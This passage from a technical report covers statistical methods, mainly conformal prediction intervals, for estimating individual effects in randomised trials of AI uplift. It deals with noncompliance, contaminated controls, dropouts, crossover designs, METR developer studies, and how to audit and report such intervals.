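Several newer methods aim for coverage that is approximately right for each person. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes one by Hore and Barber that keeps the exact average guarantee and adds a conditional guarantee in a randomised sense. It also notes that the field has lacked an objective way to compare such methods' conditional coverage. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) reports that methods that all reach the target as the data grow can differ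 substantially in finite samples, and it proposes a way to choose among them that preserves the average guarantee. With only 76 controls, an analyst would have little data for judging which method covers each kind of person best, so a few broad groups fixed before the trial are probably safer.

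## When participants do not use the model, use one anyway, or drop out

The intervals so far treat every score in the AI arm as Y(1), the result with the model, and every score in the control arm as Y(0), the result without one. That is correct only if people comply with their assignment, but some people in the AI arm barely open the model, some controls find one elsewhere, and some people in both arms leave before the end.

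### Analysing people by assigned arm

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in their assigned arm, regardless of what they did during the trial. Y(1) is then the result a person would get if assigned to the AI arm, and Y(0) is the result they would get if assigned to the control arm. The analyst still sees the results of a random selection of people in each arm, so the ranking argument works as before. A 90% interval has at least 90% coverage even if nobody in the AI arm opens the model.

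Such an interval describes the effect of being offered the model, which can differ greatly from the effect of using it. The offer presumably changes nothing for someone who would never open the model, even if using it would have helped them a lot. The effect of the offer is useful for deciding whether to release a model publicly, if people outside the trial would use it about as much as the participants did. It is less useful for judging how much the model could help someone determined to use it. Hong and colleagues estimated the effect of the offer in their main analysis of the laboratory trial, and analysed participants in the arms they were assigned to even if they withdrew or breached the protocol.

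Assignment to an arm can also affect participants in ways unrelated to using a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes controls who lose motivation from knowing they are missing out, which inflates measured uplift, and controls who work harder to prove they can keep up, which reduces it. An intention-to-treat interval includes both effects. The laboratory trial shows little sign of either. Participants in both arms rated their effort at 5.7 on average in the first week, and in the eighth week the averages were 5.4 in the control arm and 5.1 in the AI arm.

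### Comparing users with non-users

An analyst interested in the effect of use might group people by whether they actually used the model, which is called an as-treated analysis. This can fail. In an invented trial, each arm has 100 people, half of whom would score 70 without AI and half 30. Only the 50 weaker people in the AI arm open the model. They all score 60 with it, so the true effect on each of them is +30.

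The analyst needs a lower limit on Y(0) to get an upper limit on the effect for these users. With a 35% miss rate, the lower limit is the ⌊0.35(n + 1)⌋-th smallest score among n people without AI. The as-treated analysis calibrates on all 150 non-users, who are the 100 controls and the 50 stronger people in the AI arm. Fifty of them scored 30 and the rest scored 70, so the 52nd smallest score is 70. The effect therefore appears to be at most 60 − 70 = −10. This upper limit should be right at least 65% of the time, but it is wrong for all 50 users, and it leads the analyst to conclude that the model lowered every user's score.

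Calibrating on the 100 assigned controls gives the 35th smallest score instead, which is 30. The upper bound on the effect is then +30, which is correct for every user.

A per-protocol analysis leaves out people who did not follow the protocol, in this case the 50 in the AI arm who never opened the model. This gives the right limit for users, because all the controls remain. But to predict Y(1) for the controls, the analyst has only the 50 users, who are all weak and scored 60. The model would appear to lower every strong control's score by 10 points, whatever its true effect on them.

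Lei and Candès allow an analysis by actual use if compliance is "ignorable", meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone uses the model is unrelated to their potential outcomes. In the invented trial, a pre-test that separated the weaker and stronger halves would satisfy this condition. Half of the weaker people used the model and none of the stronger ones did. If e(x) is now the probability of use, the weight e(x)/(1 − e(x)) is 1 for weaker non-users and 0 for stronger ones. The analyst in effect calibrates on the 50 weaker controls, and the lower limit is again 30.

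Researchers set the probability of assignment but have to estimate the probability of use, so the guarantee becomes approximate. Lei and Candès call it doubly robust because, as the training and calibration sets grow, coverage approaches the target if the analyst accurately estimates either the probability of use or the relevant percentiles of the outcome for each kind of person. The theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum coverage for a trial with 76 controls. *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding* (Vovk and Wang, 2026) gives guarantees for finite samples, but these guarantees also require data on the factor that influences both treatment and outcome.

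The assumption of ignorable compliance is hard to defend in an uplift trial, because people may well turn to a model because they are stuck, and no survey before the trial can record who will get stuck.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

An analyst who doubts that compliance is ignorable can calculate how far from ignorable it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) measures this departure with a number Γ (gamma). Among people with the same recorded characteristics, a hidden factor such as persistence may multiply or divide the odds of using the model by at most Γ. Γ = 1 means that compliance is ignorable.

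For Γ above 1, the analyst knows each non-user's weight only to within a range, and the method assumes the worst case. It gives the people with the k smallest error scores the lowest weights in their ranges, and everyone else, including the participant, the highest. If everyone has the same recorded characteristics, the analyst uses the smallest k for which

k / (k + Γ²(n + 1 − k)) ≥ 1 − α.

When Γ = 1, this is the ordinary rule. A finite 90% interval requires at least 9Γ² non-users. The table, calculated for this report, shows how quickly that requirement grows with Γ.

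| Γ | Fewest non-users for a finite 90% interval | Error score used with 76 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7th largest |
| 1.5 | 21 | 3rd largest |
| 2 | 36 | 2nd largest |
| 2.5 | 57 | Largest |
| 3 | 81 | None: interval includes everything |

Jin and colleagues summarise the evidence about a person with the Γ-value, the smallest Γ at which the interval includes zero. In the invented trial, the as-treated analysis found that the model had harmed every user, but this finding disappears once Γ exceeds about 1.03, so a hidden factor that changed the odds of use by only about 3% could explain it. The real hidden factor affected use far more than that, because none of the stronger participants opened the model.

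In data on students who did or did not receive a mindset intervention, Jin and colleagues used a 10% miss rate and found that 20% of students had Γ-values above 1.05 and 7.2% had values above 2. If the true Γ is at most 2, a student who did not benefit has at most a 10% chance of a Γ-value above 2. This guarantee holds on average, so it does not apply to students selected for their high values.

Researchers cannot determine the true Γ from the data. A rough guide is how much the recorded characteristics change the odds of use, since a hidden factor might change them about as much. Jin and colleagues tested their method on calibration sets of 500 to 5,000. Its coverage stayed above the target even with estimated odds of treatment, while intervals that ignored the hidden factor fell below the target.

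### A guarantee for people who would use the model

Researchers can use the intention-to-treat interval to study the effect of using the model without assuming anything about why people use it. If controls have no access to the model, the people who use it in the AI arm are exactly the compliers in that arm. They would have worked without it if assigned to control, so for them the effect of being offered the model is the effect of using it. But the 90% coverage is an average over compliers and everyone else, and the misses may be mostly among compliers.

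The total number of misses limits how bad this can be. If compliers make up a share π of the participants, then

α ≥ P(miss) ≥ π × P(miss, for a complier),

so the miss rate among compliers is at most α/π. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, prove this for groups defined by recorded characteristics. The same reasoning works for compliers because assignment does not change who is a complier. When half the participants are compliers, a 90% interval misses at most 20% of them. When only a tenth are, it could miss them all.

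To get 90% coverage among compliers, the analyst runs the ordinary method with a miss rate of απ. The table shows the effect of this lower rate, again calculated for this report.

| Share of compliers, π | Miss rate to use | Fewest controls for a finite interval | Error score used with 76 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 9 | 7th largest |
| 80% | 8% | 12 | 6th largest |
| 50% | 5% | 19 | 3rd largest |
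| 25% | 2.5% | 39 | Largest |
| 10% | 1% | 99 | None: interval includes everything |

The analyst has to estimate π from the AI arm and should choose a cautious value. If 50 of 100 people used the model, the true share could plausibly be as low as 41%, which raises the minimum number of controls from 19 to 24. The bound also applies to compliers in the control arm, but nobody can identify them.

Participants usually differ in how much they use a model, not just in whether they use it. In the laboratory trial, participants' total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Two of the 77 people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without opening the tools. If a user is anyone who opened a model, π is 75/77, and a 90% interval misses at most 10.3% of users. For the half who used the models most, the interval misses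 at most about 20%. Both limits are valid because membership in each group depends only on how people would behave if offered the model.

Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between heavier use and success at cell culture. The odds ratio for one standard deviation more tokens per session was 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). This estimate is too imprecise to show that use is unrelated to ability, so it does not support treating compliance as ignorable.

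The share of compliers also depends on how researchers run the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that participants are more likely to use an AI tool that is easy and enjoyable. Several people interviewed for the standard said results in the AI arm depend heavily on participants' skill with such tools. Compliers in a trial with a clumsy interface may therefore differ from those in a trial with a good one.

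### Using assignment as an instrument

Barber, Candès and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than using the stricter miss rate if it must guarantee coverage for every possible group of a given size. But compliers are only one group, and a trial contains more information about them.

Rubin's *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* recommends sorting people into groups, called principal strata, by how they would behave under each assignment. In a trial where controls cannot get the model, the strata are people who would use it if offered (compliers) and people who would never use it. If the offer affects results only through use, assignment is an instrumental variable, which changes who gets a treatment but does not affect the outcome in any other way. The people in the AI arm who never opened the model then show how never-users score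 without it, and the analyst can subtract that group's contribution from the control arm's results.

In the invented trial, the control arm has 50 people who scored 70 and 50 who scored 30. The 50 non-users in the AI arm all scored 70. Removing 50 scores of 70 from the control arm leaves 50 scores of 30, which is what the compliers would have scored without AI.

The subtraction is inexact because random assignment can split the stronger people unevenly between the arms. If assignment had put 52 of them in the AI arm and 48 in the control arm, the analyst would subtract 52 scores of 70 from 48 and be left with minus four people. The method becomes accurate as a trial grows, but it has no guarantee in small samples. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (2026) demonstrates a Bayesian mixture model and a weighting method on a medical trial.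 The mixture model can be used without assuming that assignment acts only through treatment. Both methods estimate survival curves and average effects for each stratum, not intervals for individuals.

Conformal methods with instrumental variables are very new. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables*, know of no earlier distribution-free method that uses an instrument to handle missing outcomes. Their identification index measures how much of the outcome's distribution the data can capture when the analyst combines the instrument's different values. If the index is below the target coverage, every valid distribution-free interval is infinitely wide on average. If it is above the target, informative intervals are possible, and their method achieves approximate coverage.

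Lee and colleagues study missing outcomes in general rather than treatment effects, but their result has a consequence for uplift. A trial records results with the model only for people who use it. If half of those offered the model never open it, the trial has no data on what that half could do with it. However large the trial, a valid 90% interval for everyone's result with the model can be informative only if at least 90% of people use the model when offered it.

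### Controls who used a model

When a control secretly uses a model, the error score calculated from their result may be too small. If the analyst believes that at most m controls did this but does not know which ones, they can use the (k + m)-th smallest error score instead of the k-th. At least k of the k + m smallest scores belong to people who complied. The cut-off is therefore at least as large as it would have been if everyone had complied, and the guarantee holds.

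In the laboratory trial, firewalls blocked language models for the control arm during sessions, and the rules forbade controls from using them elsewhere. Four of the 76 controls still admitted using AI, two once and two occasionally. Another 65 said they never had, and seven gave no data. Between four and 11 controls may therefore have used a model, or more if some of the 65 did not admit it. The table shows the consequences for a calibration set of 76.

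| Controls who may have used a model, m | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15th largest error score | 7th largest | 3rd largest |
| 2 | 13th largest | 5th largest | Largest |
| 4 | 11th largest | 3rd largest | Unbounded |
| 11 | 4th largest | Unbounded | Unbounded |

The 90% interval stays finite with four such controls but not with 11. With 11, the highest coverage a finite interval can guarantee is 65/77, or 84%. A few contaminated controls also leave little room for non-use in the AI arm. If only half the participants are compliers, the interval already requires the third largest error score, so it stays finite only if m is at most 2.

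Hong and colleagues repeated their analysis without the four controls who admitted using AI, and their conclusions did not change. Leaving people out is riskier for a conformal interval, because the four might have been unusual. With the remaining 72 controls, the ordinary 90% rule sets the cut-off at the 66th smallest error score, which guarantees coverage of only 66/77, or about 86%. If the analyst knows who the four were, the safe method is to count their error scores as infinite, which moves the cut-off to the 70th smallest of the other 72 scores.

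These corrections assume the worst case. Someone who asked a model one question in eight weeks probably scored about the same as they would have without it. If AI mostly helps, contamination raises the controls' scores, so uncorrected intervals tend to understate uplift.

### The per-protocol result for cell culture

The clearest sign of uplift on any single task in the laboratory trial comes from a per-protocol analysis. It included only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeeded at all five tasks before the end. A committee of three, who did not know which arm anyone was in, excluded 25 people, which left 64 in each arm.

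| Cell culture | AI arm | Control arm | Difference | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by assigned arm | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Per-protocol | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

The per-protocol figures measure attendance more than use of AI. Participants also had to engage with their assigned tools at least once, but a single web search or training event was enough, so someone in the AI arm could qualify without sending a message to a model.

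Attendance happens after assignment, so being in the AI arm may have affected it. People who felt they were making no progress were probably more likely to stop coming, and the model may have changed who felt that way. The rule about finishing early also selects people partly by their success, although this can't have mattered much because only nine people completed even the core sequence. The per-protocol result therefore deserves less weight than the result by assigned arm, even though its P-value is smaller.

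The per-protocol approach can reduce the coverage of individual intervals, and the loss can be calculated. Suppose the outcome were a continuous score. The ordinary 90% rule, applied to the 64 qualifying controls, sets the cut-off at the 59th smallest error score. If the 12 excluded controls had the largest errors, that cut-off would guarantee only 59/77 coverage (about 77%) for the AI arm as a whole. If all the misses fell on the 64 people in the AI arm who qualified, their coverage could be as low as 72%.

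The complier bound applies here too, because people who would qualify if assigned to the AI arm are also a fixed group. They make up about 83% of participants, so the analyst can calibrate on all 76 controls with a miss rate of 8.3%. The cut-off is the sixth largest error score, compared with the seventh largest for an ordinary 90% interval. This restores 90% coverage for people who attended and makes the interval only slightly wider.

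### People who leave before their result exists

Dropouts caused few problems for the laboratory trial because failing to finish a task counts as a result. The published counts imply that four of the 25 people excluded from the per-protocol analysis had succeeded at cell culture. Dropouts are a bigger problem when the outcome is a score on something produced at the end, such as a written plan. Rubin compares such cases to a school programme meant to raise final test scores that some pupils leave before the test.

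If it makes sense to ask what the missing people would have scored, the analyst can treat their error scores as infinite. With 12 of 76 controls missing, a 90% interval for Y(0) is then unbounded, and the highest coverage that a finite interval can guarantee is 64/77, or 83%.

Analysing only the people who stayed can reverse the apparent effect. Suppose the model raises everyone's score by 10 points in a trial like the invented one, from 70 to 80 for strong people and from 30 to 40 for weak ones. If weak people give up without the model but stay when they have it, the average among those who stay is 60 in the AI arm and 70 in the control arm, so the model appears to lower scores by 10 points. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) explains the same problem in medicine, where some patients who survived with a treatment would have died without it, so the survivors in the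 two arms are not comparable.

That paper describes a narrower target, the effect on people who would survive under either assignment. In an uplift trial, the equivalent group is people who would stay in either arm. If the model never causes anyone to leave, every control who stays belongs to this group. An interval calibrated on those controls has its full coverage for members of the group in the AI arm, because random assignment split the group between the arms. But the analyst cannot tell which people in the AI arm would have stayed as controls.

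Attendance in the laboratory trial was similar in the two arms, with 83.1% of the AI arm and 84.2% of the control arm qualifying for the per-protocol analysis. Different kinds of people may still have stayed in each arm, since those who would stay only with AI could have balanced those who would stay only without it. Ignoring sampling error, the two percentages imply that at least 67% of participants would have qualified whichever arm they were assigned to, which is at least 81% of those who qualified in the AI arm.

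Lee and colleagues' method suggests another approach to missing scores. In their example, some survey interviewers are better than others at persuading people to take an HIV test. The interviewer serves as an instrument, because who it is affects whether a result exists but should not affect the result itself. Researchers running an uplift trial could create an instrument by randomly varying the payment for attending a final assessment. If 92% of people came for the higher payment, the data would capture at least 92% of the distribution of scores, just enough for an informative 90% interval. This requires that the payment not affect how well people do, and the coverage would still be approximate.

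### Help that passes between participants

Participants in the control group can benefit from a model without using one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of an employee who shares AI-generated templates with colleagues in the control group, which improves their performance and shrinks the measured effect. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* lists the absence of such interference among the standard assumptions, because interference makes each person's Y(0) depend on who else has the model instead of being a single number.

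Suppose that tips from the AI arm raise every control participant's score by 10 points. An interval for Y(0) then describes what a participant would have scored without the model while everyone around them still had it. The interval for the effect is 10 points too low compared with a world in which nobody had the model, so a safety assessment based on it would understate the risk.

If help reached at most m controls, the analyst can use the (k + m)-th smallest error score, just as for controls who used a model themselves. But one message to a group chat could reach every control, in which case no finite interval has guaranteed coverage.

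The laboratory trial made this unlikely during sessions. The two arms worked in separate rooms. The researchers blocked email and messaging apps, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. Participants could still have talked to each other outside the laboratory.

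## Designing the trial and checking a reported interval

Most choices that affect individual intervals, such as putting half the participants in a separate room, are hard to make once a trial is under way. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, most often in biology. The studies had a median of 110 participants. With equal arms, a study of that size would have about 55 controls, which is enough for a 90% interval for anyone in the AI arm but leaves few to spare.

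### Graded scores and a baseline test

Some interviewees recommended scoring the parts of a complex task separately, so that people who fail still provide useful data. The cell culture results showed that individual intervals also require a graded score, on a scale high enough that strong participants don't reach the maximum.

The cost is grading, and graders' errors widen the interval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true scores without AI have a standard deviation of 12 points and one grader's errors have a standard deviation of 9. Recorded scores then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 9²) = 15. If they follow a bell curve, an ideal 90% interval for Y(0) extends 24.7 points either side of the prediction. Averaging three graders' marks reduces that to 21.5. Perfect grading would only reduce it to 19.7, so money for more graders is probably better spent on a baseline test.

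A test whose correlation with the later score is r multiplies the ideal width by √(1 − r²), again assuming bell-curve scores. A correlation of 0.3 narrows the interval by 5%, and a correlation of 0.8 narrows it by 40%. Halving the width requires a correlation of 0.87, which few short tests will reach.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, obtained a useful predictor with little extra effort. Before randomising each programming task, they asked the developer how long it would take with and without AI. The forecasts for work without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times, enough to narrow an interval by about 19% under the same formula. In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in that condition, and adjusting for this reduced the estimate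 to 19%.

Novices probably cannot forecast their own performance this well. A short, similar task done without AI before assignment seems a better test for them. It takes participants' time and gives them all some practice, so the potential outcomes then describe people who have already practised.

### How many people to put in each arm

The controls calibrate the intervals for the AI arm, so a small trial may need more controls than AI users. With 30 people, two equal arms of 15 are too small for 95% intervals, which require at least 19 controls. Assigning 20 people to control and 10 to AI provides enough controls, and the 10 AI users are still enough to give each control a 90% interval. The confidence interval for the average effect is then about 6% wider than with equal arms, if scores vary equally in both arms. With 150 people, there is little reason to use unequal arms.

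Testing a second model in the same trial may cost less than testing the first. According to a post for METR, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but most of the costs were fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once participants are there. If researchers randomise people among two models and a control arm at the same time, they can use the same controls to calibrate the intervals for both models, though an unlucky sample of controls would then affect both sets of intervals.

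### Usage logs and blocking

Logs should record who used which version of a model, when and how much. Analysts need this to estimate the share of compliers and to find out whether the treatment changed during the trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a public model had started refusing more requests although its name had stayed the same. The interviewees would like developers to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

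Screen recordings capture more than a provider's logs, but they take far longer to analyse. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds. In the usable recordings, developers did not use AI on about a sixth of the tasks where it was allowed, and they used it in 3 of the 54 recordings where it was forbidden.

The interviewees suggest keeping controls away from AI with measures such as restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two arms, and payments that reward compliance. Some also offer an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. An amnesty helps with individual intervals because it lets the analyst count the controls who used AI. The interviewees would then exclude those people, but it is safer to keep them and choose a larger cut-off.

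Researchers also have to decide what the control arm's "internet" includes, because this defines Y(0). Hong and colleagues blocked the AI summaries in search engines, while Becker and colleagues allowed ordinary search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes.

### A plan that fixes the analysis

Before anyone sees the results by arm, the analysis plan should state:

- the target, such as the effect of being offered the model on a participant in the AI arm
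- the coverage level, or every level if there are several
- which controls will fit the prediction and which will calibrate it
- the random seed for the split, or a rule for obtaining one
- the prediction model and the error score
- how to treat missing results and contaminated controls.

An analyst who can choose among splits can reduce coverage substantially without noticing. Suppose a trial has 95 controls and a prediction made in advance. The analyst divides the controls into five calibration sets of 19, calculates a 90% cut-off from each and reports the narrowest interval. By the Beta distribution for sets of 19, average coverage would be about 82% instead of at least 90%. Coverage would fall less if the splits shared some controls, but the plan should still allow only one split.

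Registering a seed is not enough if someone could have tried several first. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem when assigning people to arms by registering the times at which they would take numbers from a public randomness beacon run by NIST, the US standards agency. Nobody could know those numbers in advance. The same method would work for splitting the controls and would take almost no extra work.

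A fixed plan limits how researchers can respond to surprises. On the second day of the laboratory trial, for example, so few people had passed the pipetting task that the researchers relaxed the requirement for moving on to later tasks. A plan can allow for such changes by specifying who may make them and requiring that they do so without knowing the results by arm.

### Crossover designs

In a crossover trial, each person works both with and without AI, in random order, so the second result comes from someone who has already done one task.

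Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone would score 40 on a first task without AI and 60 with it, so the true effect of AI is 20 points for each person. Doing one task adds 10 points to the score on the next. If people do the first task with AI and the next without it, they score another 6 points higher on the second, because they remember some of what they learned from the model. Statisticians call this lasting effect of the AI carry-over.

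| Order | First task | Second task | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 60 with AI | 56 without AI | +4 |
| AI second | 40 without AI | 70 with AI | +30 |

The trial measures everyone's effect incorrectly. Practice cancels out when the two orders are averaged, because it lowers the apparent effect in one order and raises it in the other. Carry-over remains, so the average is 17 instead of 20. Comparing only the first tasks gives the correct 20, but that amounts to an ordinary trial with two separate arms.

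A conformal interval calibrated on the differences for people who had AI first would shrink to exactly +4 and miss the true effect every time. A break between tasks helps in trials of drugs that leave the body, but people do not reliably forget what they have learned. Crossover designs therefore suit short questions better than an eight-week laboratory course, where learning is much of what the trial measures.

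### Randomising tasks within a person

METR's trials of software developers randomised tasks instead of the order of two conditions. In the trial that Becker and colleagues describe, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Nobody did the same task twice, so practice from an earlier attempt could not distort the results. But each task has a result for only one of the two conditions, so the effect of allowing AI on that task remains unknown.

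The analysis used the model

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI was allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error.

Here α is a constant unrelated to the miss rate, and β gives the percentage change in time. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had forecast a 24% saving and still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%, so asking participants how they would have done in the other condition is no substitute for observing it.

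With many tasks per developer, one can estimate the average effect on each, but not precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the overall slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. If each developer did the same number of tasks and all tasks were equally noisy, one developer's interval would be about four times as wide on the log scale, because each contributed a sixteenth of the data. For a developer with an estimated slowdown of 19%, it would run from 36% less time to 121% more. By the same rough calculation, narrowing that interval to about 10% either way would take around 600 tasks from that developer.

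Carry-over can also occur between different tasks. Becker and colleagues note that developers who rely on AI may lose some of their skill at working without it, which would worsen the results without AI and make AI look more helpful. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning the assignments, so they could have saved their most energetic hours for work without AI. The researchers found no sign of this but could not rule it out.

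### When participants avoid working without AI

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and concluded that the results were unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

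Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the trial were the ones expected to benefit most.

Randomising the remaining tasks cannot correct for the tasks that developers hold back. Suppose developers hold back 40% of their tasks and the intervals cover 90% of the effects on the rest. If the intervals miss every effect on the tasks held back, coverage over all tasks is only 54%. The laboratory trial had a milder form of this problem because Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused randomisation. Refusals will probably become more common as people grow used to AI.

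METR suggests shorter, better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed task. Assigning each developer to one condition throughout would stop them from choosing tasks based on the condition, but developers' reluctance to join would become a bigger problem and the trial would have less statistical power.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that left out the condition without AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for training a language model, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This design gives participants less reason to refuse, but Y(0) becomes the result with an older model. That comparison is sensible when the older model is already public, but it cannot show whether a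 model crosses a threshold like Google's, which compares people with a baseline without generative AI.

### Conformal intervals for repeated assignments

Repeated results from the same person are not exchangeable. Bose and Dempsey (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework*, calibrate on noisy stand-ins for the effects, like those of Alaa and colleagues, and allow for the lack of exchangeability. For the stand-ins, coverage is at least

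1 − α − Σ wₖdₖ.

Here wₖ is the weight on an earlier result, and dₖ, between 0 and 1, is how much the joint distribution of error scores would change if that result and the new one swapped places. Analysts usually do not know dₖ, so they cannot calculate the guaranteed level. They can only try to give most of the weight to results that resemble the new one, usually the most recent.

Bose and Dempsey simulated a treatment whose effect suddenly turned from positive to negative. When they gave all the calibration data equal weight, coverage for new people stayed below the 95% target after the change. Weights that shrank by 30% for each step away in time maintained coverage. A model update midway through an uplift trial could cause a similar jump in the effect. But the simulations used 2,000 people, and the intervals can be wide even with that much data. In a real trial that randomised phone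 notifications each week for 1,563 medical interns, 95% intervals for the effect on mood averaged between 5.6 and 5.9 points wide, on a scale from 1 to 10.

### Auditing a reported interval

Published accounts often omit information that an auditor needs. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study complained that readers of developers' model cards often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week. An auditor can do a basic audit of one interval with the analysis plan, the number of people at each stage, the prediction, the controls' error scores and the participant's own score, none of which reveals how to do the hazardous task.

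An auditor can then work through these steps:

1. Compare the target, level, split and seed with the registered plan, and check the date of any change.
2. Count the controls at assignment, in the training set and in the calibration set. Account for anyone who disappears between assignment and calibration.
3. Recompute k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, find the k-th smallest error score and rebuild the interval. Unequal odds of assignment require weights.
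4. Rerun the code. Check that no calibration scores influenced the fit, unless the method was full conformal or the jackknife+, and that researchers measured the characteristics before assignment.
5. Ask how the person in the report was chosen, since the guarantee does not apply to someone singled out for a high score.
6. Test the interval for Y(0) on controls whom the analyst used for neither fitting nor calibration.

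In an invented trial, 40 people in each arm are asked to write plans, which graders mark out of 100. Six controls never hand in a plan, and the researchers leave them out. The prediction for Y(0) is 45, and the four largest error scores among the other 34 controls are 20, 21, 27 and 38. For a participant who scored 70 with AI, the researchers report a 90% interval of +5 to +45.

| Calculation | Error score used | Interval for Y(0) | Interval for the effect |
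|---|---|---|---|
| As reported, 90% | 20, the 31st smallest | [25, 65] | [5, 45] |
| 90% with the correct k, six controls left out | 21, the 32nd smallest | [24, 66] | [4, 46] |
| 90% with all 40 controls | None | [0, 100] | [−30, 70] |
| 80% with all 40 controls | 27, the 33rd smallest | [18, 72] | [−2, 52] |

The researchers rounded up 0.9 × 34 instead of 0.9 × 35, which barely matters here, but they also left out six controls, which matters much more. If the analyst counts those controls' unknown error scores as infinite, k is 37 and only 34 scores are finite, so the 90% interval has to include every possible score. The reported interval guarantees coverage of only 31/41, or 76%.

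### What a coverage test can detect

Researchers can fairly test the interval for Y(0) on controls because the trial recorded their Y(0). With 76 controls, they might calibrate on 56 and hold out 20. By the ranking argument, a correct 90% interval has about a 5% chance of missing five or more of the 20, so that many misses would be a reasonable sign of a problem. But if true coverage were only 75%, the test would detect the problem just 59% of the time. It is therefore more reliable at catching a serious coding error than a moderate loss of coverage.

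Testing the intervals on the controls used for calibration proves nothing, because the cut-off is chosen to include at least 90% of them. Leaving out one control at a time does not help if the prediction was made in advance, because with 76 controls and no ties, exactly 69 would fall inside their intervals whatever their scores. Even a test on held-out controls cannot detect that controls secretly used AI, since this would affect the held-out and calibration controls alike.

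No test on a parallel-arm trial, where each person works in only one arm, can check coverage of the individual effect. In the invented four-person population, scores without AI are 20, 40, 60 and 80 in equal shares, so [20, 60] is a valid 75% interval for Y(0). For someone who scored 90 with AI, subtracting this interval from 90 gives an effect between +30 and +70. Under "one large gain", that person is an Ada, and the interval contains her effect of +70. Under "even gains", the person is a Dev, and the interval misses his effect of +10. An auditor cannot tell from the trial which pattern holds, and so cannot count the misses.

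Bose and Dempsey acknowledge that true coverage can never be computed on real data, and report coverage of the stand-ins instead. In the interns' data, the intervals covered the stand-ins at close to the 95% target rate. In their simulations, where they knew the true effects, the intervals again covered about 95% of the stand-ins, but coverage of the true effects ranged from 96% to 100%. Passing this check is therefore mildly reassuring, but it does not show how much wider than necessary the intervals are.

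### Reporting the result

Here is a misleading statement about the invented trial with 40 people in each arm:

> There is a 90% chance that the model raised this participant's score by 5 to 45 points, and our tests confirmed this coverage. The model therefore gives novices substantial uplift.

It turns an average guarantee into a probability for one person, ignores the six missing controls, claims a test that nobody could have carried out, and generalises from one participant to all novices. Suppose that the plan had specified both 80% and 90% intervals, and that the researchers had drawn the participant at random from the AI arm. They could then write:

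> We randomly assigned 80 people to two equal arms, and counted the six controls who handed in no plan as having unlimited errors. We then drew one participant at random from the AI arm. For that person, the 80% interval for the effect of being offered the model runs from −2 to +52 points, and the 90% interval includes every possible effect. The 80% guarantee is an average over participants and random assignments, and we cannot check whether this person's interval contains their true effect. We report the average effect separately, because this interval does not estimate it.
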